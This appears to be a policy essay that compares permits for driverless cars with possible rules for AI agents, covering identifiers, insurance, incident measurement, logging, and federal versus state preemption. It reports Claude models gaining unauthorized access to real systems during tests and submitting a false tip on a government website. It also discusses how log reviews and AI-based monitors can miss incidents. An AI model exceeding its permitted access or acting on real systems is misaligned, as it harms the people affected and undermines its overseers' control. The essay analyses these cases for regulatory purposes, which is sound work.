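A driverless taxi has a license plate, and usually one company is responsible for it. An AI agent may use one company's model and another's tools, and take instructions from a user who knows neither company. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem, and notes that agents may also pass tasks to other agents with different developers and users. Someone harmed by a mistake may not know whom to blame, or even that an agent was involved.

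The Philadelphia case was simple because Anthropic had made the model and was also running the test. Even so, the police could not have traced the tip from the form, because the model left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). If Anthropic had not come forward, the tip would have remained anonymous spam.

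An agent identifier would be the closest substitute for a license plate. A registry would give a company a hard-to-forge digital credential, which the company's agent would present whenever it logged in, signed something or made a payment. The website the agent was using would look up who was responsible for it and whether its permission was still valid. A car with a suspended registration can still be driven until someone stops it. For AI models, Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check the model's registration on every call, so a suspension would take effect at the next call.

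License plates work partly because a car without one is conspicuous, whereas an agent without an identifier looks much like a person using a browser. So honest companies would identify their agents and fraudsters would not, unless websites required visitors to prove who they are before taking risky actions, as banks already do. If every website required proof of identity, many people would lose a harmless anonymity, which seems too much to give up to catch unregistered agents on sites where they can do little damage.

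Downloadable weights, the files that make up a trained model, are a harder problem because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers without an identifier. The developer cannot switch that copy off. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it has downloaded for internal use.

A law could give the duty to whoever runs the agent instead of whoever trained the model, much as California licenses the company that operates driverless taxis. This should work for businesses with premises, customers and bank accounts. It would do little to stop fraudsters who run downloaded models, since they are already breaking the law, and the best defence against them is for banks to refuse the payments.

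Insurance could spare victims from working out which of several companies was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, as Interface explains, insurers compensate victims promptly and then recover the money from the responsible manufacturer or software developer. An AI agent's identifier could link to a similar policy. The insurer would have to determine who was at fault, but it could afford the lawyers and engineers to do it. Victims of unidentified agents would still need something like the funds that pay people hit by uninsured drivers.

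### Agents have no equivalent of the mile

Waymo can report 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a rate based on a standard unit, but researchers have not even agreed on what an AI agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI defines agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program could easily meet one definition and not the other.

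The measures that Lassiter and Bent collect also have different denominators. One gives the share of tasks in which an agent made exactly the right calls to its tools. Another, the Tool Dexterity Index, averages a score for each opportunity to use a tool: +1 for the best choice, −0.5 for ignoring a better tool and −1 for misuse. Neither measure was designed to show how much damage an agent does. On the index, for example, a pointless search and a payment to the wrong person could both score −1.

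The choice of unit can greatly change how safe an agent appears. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 travel bookings of 20 steps each and gets one step wrong in 10 of them. It fails in 1 percent of its bookings but only 0.05 percent of its steps, and its developer will be tempted to advertise the rate per step.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the four incidents, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower,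 mostly because the larger set contains so much activity where such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

Miles have a milder version of this problem, since some are much more hazardous than others, but they are still useful. Regulators could therefore manage without one universal unit by choosing a unit for each job. For payments, they might measure mistakes per 10,000 payments and money lost per million dollars paid. For prescriptions, they would measure wrong renewals per thousand. A general assistant would need several such rates, one for each kind of action that can do serious harm.

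Once a regulator has a unit, agents are easier to test than cars. A company needs a fleet and a lot of time to drive a million miles, but it could try a million practice payments on a copy of a banking website in far less time. The copy has to be properly sealed off, though. In all four incidents, Claude was told during the test that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

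### Errors that nobody reports

A serious car crash has witnesses, and usually an injured person, a police report and an insurance claim. Cruise left the worst part of its San Francisco crash out of its first federal report, but the DMV learned of it from another agency within days.

An agent's mistake may leave no one in a position to complain. Interface gives the example of a lost job opportunity. A person whom an agent wrongly drops from a shortlist will probably never find out. Other harms, such as the spread of false information, appear only at a large scale, and no single victim can show that they happened. In Philadelphia, marking the tip as spam kept investigators from wasting time on it, but it also gave nobody a reason to ask where the tip came from.

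The usual reply is to keep logs, which can cover everything an agent did, while California requires only 30 seconds of sensor data from a driverless car before a collision. But someone has to read the logs, and Anthropic's searches show how hard that is. The first search, in July, relied on an AI agent to search the 141,000 transcripts and left out a further set in which the AI also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, while compiling transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. It contained the fourth incident, from January.

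Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not missed many similar cases. A review by people or by another company's model would be stronger evidence, because a Claude reviewer may overlook the same things that a Claude agent does. The result also did not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic reported several a month later.

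The January incident came to light while the company was preparing material for an outsider. A regulator could make such preparation routine by requiring companies to give an independent evaluator a sample of logs every month. The logs will often contain users' private messages and account details, so the evaluator would need to follow strict confidentiality rules, and the regulator might see only the cases the evaluator flagged.

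Websites keep records too. The Philadelphia police found the tip easily once they knew to look for it. If agents had to identify themselves, the police could have searched for every form an agent had submitted, without waiting for Anthropic. A regulator could then compare a company's log with the records of the sites its agents had visited, which would make it harder to conceal a failure.

Reporting rules for AI agents would need two deadlines. NHTSA gives companies five days to report a serious crash after learning of it. That works for cars because companies usually learn of a serious crash quickly. A developer that seldom reads its logs could meet the same deadline and still report a mistake months after it happened. The 81 days in Philadelphia include the time Anthropic took to notice the tip and the time it took to tell the police. A rule could require companies to review risky actions,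 such as submissions to government websites, within a week, and allow five more days to report what they found.

Anthropic did better on disclosure than on detection. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House and published its own account. It withheld the names of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Withholding the names from the public is reasonable, but a regulator would need them to check the account with the people affected.

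Companies that report no failures may not be looking for them. In the 2025 index, fewer than 20 percent of developers disclosed a formal safety policy, and fewer than 10 percent reported a safety evaluation by outsiders. If a regulator penalized only the failures that companies disclosed, other companies would have a reason to keep their logs closed.

### One fault in many copies

Driverless cars already make some mistakes together, as seven Waymos did in May 2026. But Waymo has to buy and equip every extra car, while a company that hosts an agent can start thousands more copies as soon as it has the computers to run them.

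Suppose an update to an AI agent introduces a fault that causes one harmful action in every 10,000 tasks. The total number of harmful actions depends on how many tasks the agent's copies perform before someone notices the fault.

| Tasks per day | Harmful actions if the company stops the agent after 5 days | Harmful actions if it takes 81 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 81 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 8,100 |

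A permit that initially capped the number of daily tasks would therefore limit the damage from an undiscovered fault. This is a better reason for staged permits than the hope that a short trial will prove an agent safe. The table is based on a fault that occurs at a steady rate. If a popular website changed its layout and every copy of an agent made the same mistake that afternoon, even a quick search of the logs would come too late, and only the cap would limit the damage.

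Shared software also makes repairs quicker. Waymo can update its whole fleet over the air, and a company that hosts its agent can likewise correct or stop every copy at once, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June. If the weights are downloadable, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Carmakers can trace owners through registrations, but nobody has a list of who holds a copy of a downloaded model.

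### What carries over from car permits

| Part of the car model | Does it transfer to AI agents? | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stages that begin with limited use | Yes | A cap on tasks or spending that rises with evidence |
| A safety case before release | Yes | An argument about a stated set of tools and uses |
| Suspension and restriction | Yes, for hosted agents | The company stops the agent or removes a tool |
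| Operating domain | Needs a substitute | Limits on accounts, tools and payments that someone outside the model enforces |
| Number plates | Need a substitute | Agent identifiers, which banks and important websites check |
| Roads as the place of enforcement | Need a substitute | Checks where agents reach banks, pharmacies and government sites |
| Miles driven | Need a substitute | A count of payments, renewals or other actions, chosen for each sector |
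| Crash reports | Need a substitute | Logs, outside sampling and a deadline for reviewing risky actions |
| Impounding a vehicle | No | An agent leaves nothing to tow, though a bank can refuse its credential |
| A recall that reaches every copy | No, for downloaded weights | Whoever runs the model has to install the repair |
| One permit for all driving within a set area | No, for general assistants | Separate permissions for risky kinds of action |

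Most of the substitutes depend on one another. An identifier does nothing unless a bank refuses agents that lack one, and a bank can't look up an agent's spending limit if the agent has no identifier. An outside evaluator can compare a company's log with a website's records only if both show which agent was acting. A state that adopted only one of these measures would get much less from it than California gets from number plates, because California already had registered vehicles, mapped roads and police who could stop a car when it began licensing driverless cars.

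## Should national rules override the states?

Identifiers and outside limits for AI agents would work best if they were the same in every state, which is an argument for a national law. But a national law could override the rules states already have, which lawyers call preemption. Congress first tried to write such a law for driverless cars in 2017.

### Why the 2017 bills failed

The House passed its bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, without opposition that September. A Senate committee unanimously approved its own version, AV START, a month later. Both bills would have stopped states from regulating the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, but would have left them in control of registration, insurance and traffic law.

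AV START's sponsors then sought every senator's agreement to pass it without debate, a procedure that a single objection can stop. One Republican and several Democrats objected, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* (2017). Dianne Feinstein of California opposed the bill, which would have overridden her state's existing rules. In March 2018, she and four other Democrats published a letter objecting to the bill's treatment of safety, security and state powers. Elaine Herzberg was killed in a crash in Arizona the same month, and Reason (2018) reports that the crash made cautious senators more reluctant.

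Trial lawyers also resisted the bill because they wanted injured people to keep the right to sue under state law and not be forced into private arbitration. In December 2018 their association said it could support new wording on both points, but it then withdrew its support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* (2018). Senator John Thune, who co-wrote the bill, declared it dead later that month.

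Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, still blames an industry that profits when people get hurt. Trial lawyers do have a financial interest, but their objection had some merit. If a state cannot refuse a company permission, the threat of a lawsuit is one of the few pressures on the company to be careful.

If the bills had passed, California might have lost its permit system. The DMV suspended Cruise in 2023 over what its car did after a collision. Cruise could have argued that the state was regulating performance, which only the federal government could do under them. But NHTSA still had no comprehensive safety standard at the end of 2024, so Congress would have removed the states' rules years before it had anything to replace them.

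### The 2026 bills

A SELF DRIVE Act introduced in February 2026 would make safety cases a national requirement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), a company could not sell a driverless car without one. In it, the company would have to explain how the car recognizes the limits of its operating domain, reaches a safe stop, and responds to emergency workers and school buses. NHTSA would have to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the software, which is stricter than California's rules.

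But companies would certify their own safety cases and show them to NHTSA only on request. The bill also makes important parts of the safety case optional, including how the company tracks software changes, monitors cars in use and learns from near misses. Those parts cover problems like Waymo's, whose cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after several software updates.

The bill would also create a national crash database and make companies report their mileage every quarter, which would fill the biggest gap in the American safety record. But it would give companies 30 days to report a serious crash, or longer if they were slow to learn of it. The current federal order requires a report within five days of learning of the crash. Under the bill's deadline, Cruise could have waited until 1 November 2023 to report its October crash, a week after California suspended the company.

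What states could still do is less clear. Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, read the January draft as barring states and cities from regulating any automated vehicle with a safety case on file at NHTSA, though they might keep rules for vehicles already in use (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). If he is right, California's requirement of 50,000 test miles before each new stage would probably no longer apply, but its order keeping Waymo off freeways might remain in force.

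The U.S. Chamber of Commerce strongly supported the draft in its *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the draft would end companies' accountability to state and local governments.

A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, the Democrat who had helped write it, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, lists that vote as the latest action. In May the bill's sponsor tried to add the text to a wider vehicle bill, but members of the full committee wanted more work on the wording, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

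Federal rules for driverless trucks made more progress. The same week, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a five-year transport bill that would require a safety case and regular reports for these trucks. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and Democrats will control the next House.

### What NHTSA could override without Congress

NHTSA can also override state rules by setting its own standards, because a state standard on the same aspect of a vehicle's performance must be identical to the federal one. Venable lists proposed changes to the standards for gear selection, windshield defrosting, wipers and lights, and NHTSA sent a proposal on brakes for White House review in May 2026. These changes would adapt equipment rules to cars without manual controls. Adopting them would have little effect on state permits, because they don't cover how the software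 drives.

The rules on driving behaviour that Claims Journal reported in July could matter much more. If NHTSA set a standard for how a car must respond to emergency vehicles, for example, a company could argue that California can no longer set a stricter one. A weak federal standard could therefore leave the public with less protection than having no federal standard.

### National systems in Britain and Germany

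Both Britain and Germany have national laws for driverless cars, but they give local authorities different roles.

| | Who authorizes | Who investigates | Local role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Some states, with no national permit | NHTSA for defects, the National Transportation Safety Board for selected crashes, and some states | States decide whether the cars may operate |
| Britain | The national government | National inspectors, alongside the police | Taxi authorities must consent to taxi-like services |
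| Germany | The federal vehicle authority | The federal authority for the vehicle, the police for crashes | States approve the area where the cars operate |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that self-driving cars must meet. The principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. This is a harder benchmark than Waymo's, which is the average driver. The company behind the car stays responsible for how it drives, and a separate licensed operator looks after trips with no responsible person on board.

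The Act also creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, look for the cause of an incident rather than assign blame. A company can commit a crime by withholding safety information from the government, a rule that suits a case like Cruise's. The penalty is heavier if someone then dies or is seriously hurt.

Under Germany's 2021 law, the federal motor transport authority approves the vehicle, and then the state where it will run approves the operating area. A named technical supervisor must be able to switch the car off remotely. The operator must store data on events such as crashes and near-collisions, and the federal authority can demand it.

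At the end of 2025, neither Germany nor Britain had a commercial taxi fleet running without safety drivers. Cars in Germany's main trials, in Hamburg and the Frankfurt area, still carried safety drivers. Britain planned its first passenger pilots for spring 2026 and the full system for the second half of 2027. In the United States, Waymo alone had nearly 4,000 cars by May 2026.

The small fleets don't prove that national rules slow companies down, since Waymo developed its cars in California with its parent's money and Britain's law wasn't fully in force. But Germany's law had been in force for more than four years, so a single clear rule was evidently not enough to produce driverless taxis. Companies did launch them in the United States, despite the faults of its state-by-state rules.

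### The campaign against state AI laws

Congress considered overriding state AI laws before it had written a national one. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 for a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president cannot eliminate state laws. The order relies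 on lawsuits and the threat of lost money, so its legal force against a particular state law depends on the courts.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. Broadband Breakfast pointed out in late November that none of these moves was a statute. A lawsuit over Colorado's law could have tested the administration's powers, but the state replaced the law before any court ruled.

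Congress has moved towards narrower preemption. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but not state laws on AI use, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (2026) opposed the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

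Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, so Utah's prescription trial would probably be safe. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would favour the states more by overriding only state laws weaker than the federal one.

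The bill would also give the federal government a power like the California DMV's. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

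The time limits would protect a company from the open-ended wait that Cruise faced. But the threshold is very high, at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California barred Waymo from freeways although nobody had been hurt. A regulator bound by the FRONTIER Act's definition could not act on such an early warning unless the possible harm was that large.

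### Three state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, the most powerful AI models. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act targets these laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Yes | Yes | Yes |
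| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Permit before release | No | No | No |

According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California's law requires large developers to publish a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks, which it defines using much the same death and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. New York and Illinois followed with their own laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three laws very similar, apart from the Illinois audits.

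None of the three laws creates a permit, so a company does not need a state's approval to release a model or give it more autonomy, and the state has no permit to suspend. The laws are closer to NHTSA's crash reporting than to the DMV's staged permits. They also concern disasters, so a false tip on a police website would fall far below the reporting threshold.

Lawyers disagree about whether these laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, say Illinois has added to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all of them. The second view seems more accurate for now. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York allows 72 hours, but a company can satisfy both by using the shorter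 deadline. Complying with several states' laws becomes much harder when their requirements conflict.

Illinois also provides evidence against a race among states to loosen their rules. Less than seven months after the president threatened states that regulated AI, it copied two other states and added a stricter requirement. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so a developer would lose a lot of business by staying out of them.

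However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the strictest bills failed and only modest ones, which mirrored what companies already did, became law. States may have learned which rules were workable, or companies may have had the influence to block the others. The laws are too new for anyone to know whether they have prevented any harm.

### Did Colorado join a race?

Colorado, by contrast, scaled back its rules. Its 2024 AI Act was much broader than the frontier laws and covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems' effects. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

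A race would mean Colorado loosened its law to win or keep business. There is some evidence of this motive. When Polis signed the original law, he wrote that he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry. But he has also vetoed two bills that would have required human drivers in heavy driverless trucks, the second in 2026, so he may simply prefer lighter rules.

But Colorado was also under outside pressure. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the law, and the president's order threatened states with a loss of federal money. A state that backs down for these reasons is not competing with its neighbours. The case is better evidence that the federal government and a large company can pressure a state into backing down than that states are racing each other to loosen their rules. To show such a race, we would need evidence that AI companies were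 leaving Colorado for a more lenient state, or that legislators changed the law because they expected companies to leave.

Colorado postponed the start of its 2024 law to the end of June 2026 and replaced it before then, so nobody found out whether the original requirements reduced discrimination or what they cost.

### How well the case for one rule fits the car record

Supporters of a single national rule say that complying with fifty sets of requirements costs too much. If every state required its own 100,000 test miles, as California does for a light vehicle, a company would have to drive 5 million miles. Waymo would need about nine days at its spring 2026 pace, while a start-up with ten cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need almost 14 years. The cost argument is therefore strong for small companies if many states copy California without accepting each other's evidence.

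Few states require anything like this today, and the existing patchwork of state rules did not stop Waymo from growing. States can also cut compliance costs without a national law by giving credit for tests done elsewhere, as California already does for trucks.

Trucks are the strongest argument for consistent rules across states. A driverless taxi can stay in one city, but long-distance trucks often cross state lines. While California banned heavy driverless trucks, a truck from Texas had to switch to a human driver at the California border. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states are still writing truck rules amid public resistance and lawsuits. An AI agent is more like a long-distance truck than a taxi, because a single task can easily involve people and computers in several states.

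The argument about harm that crosses state borders also has support, because a state's order binds a company only in that state, while a federal recall covers cars in every state. But NHTSA can already order recalls, so this supports strengthening the federal agency rather than removing the states' authority.

### How well the case for state variety fits it

Supporters of letting states set their own rules expect the differences to produce useful trials. Experience with driverless cars offers only modest support for this, because most states collected too little data for others to learn from.

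Speed is a better argument for keeping state rules. California restricted Waymo within days, while investigations by NHTSA, the federal regulator, usually take months. NHTSA opened its Cruise investigation before California acted, but only California ordered the cars off the road. However, California could act quickly because its DMV has legal powers that most states lack.

The most persuasive argument for keeping state rules is that a national regulator may do too little. NHTSA has been slow to finish its rules on automated vehicles and has relaxed its crash-reporting requirements. If the 2017 bills had prevented states from acting, nobody would have required companies to get permission before putting driverless cars on the road.

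The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act carries the same risk. It would give NHTSA until September 2027 to write the safety-case standard, but if the agency missed the deadline, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state rules stand until the federal standard took effect.

### National minimums with state control of operation

The two levels of government could also divide the work. The federal government would collect crash reports and mileage from every company, require each to submit a safety case that NHTSA would read, and order recalls. States would decide where and when the cars could run, and could suspend or restrict them after an incident. German law already separates approval of the vehicle from approval of its operating area in this way.

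This would keep what worked in regulating driverless cars. Every state would get comparable crash rates, including Texas and Arizona, which don't collect the mileage themselves. California could still order cars off the freeway within days. Companies would write one safety case, which they could use in every state.

A vehicle's performance is hard to separate from its operation. When California suspended Cruise, it both judged how the software behaved and decided whether the cars could use its roads. A law that left "operation" to the states without defining it would lead to a lawsuit over the first serious suspension. Congress should therefore say explicitly that a state may suspend or restrict cars on safety grounds, even if they meet every federal standard.

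Floor preemption would protect stricter state rules, but someone would have to decide which rules are stricter. A shorter reporting deadline clearly is, but California's freeway ban is harder to classify because it protects road crews and may put some passengers at slightly more risk. States should not have to prove that an order like the freeway ban is "more protective" before it takes effect.

The equivalent for AI would be to separate developing a model from using it, as in the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also favours narrow, conditional preemption, with the government checking developers until a trustworthy private market for such checks exists. National incident reports make sense for models that companies offer everywhere, and states can supervise particular uses, as Utah does with prescriptions.

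But many companies that offer agents both develop and run them. If a state ordered one to report its agent's failed payments, the company could argue that it was a developer and that federal law left incident reporting to the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would need to require companies that run agents to follow state rules on what those agents do, even if they also built them.
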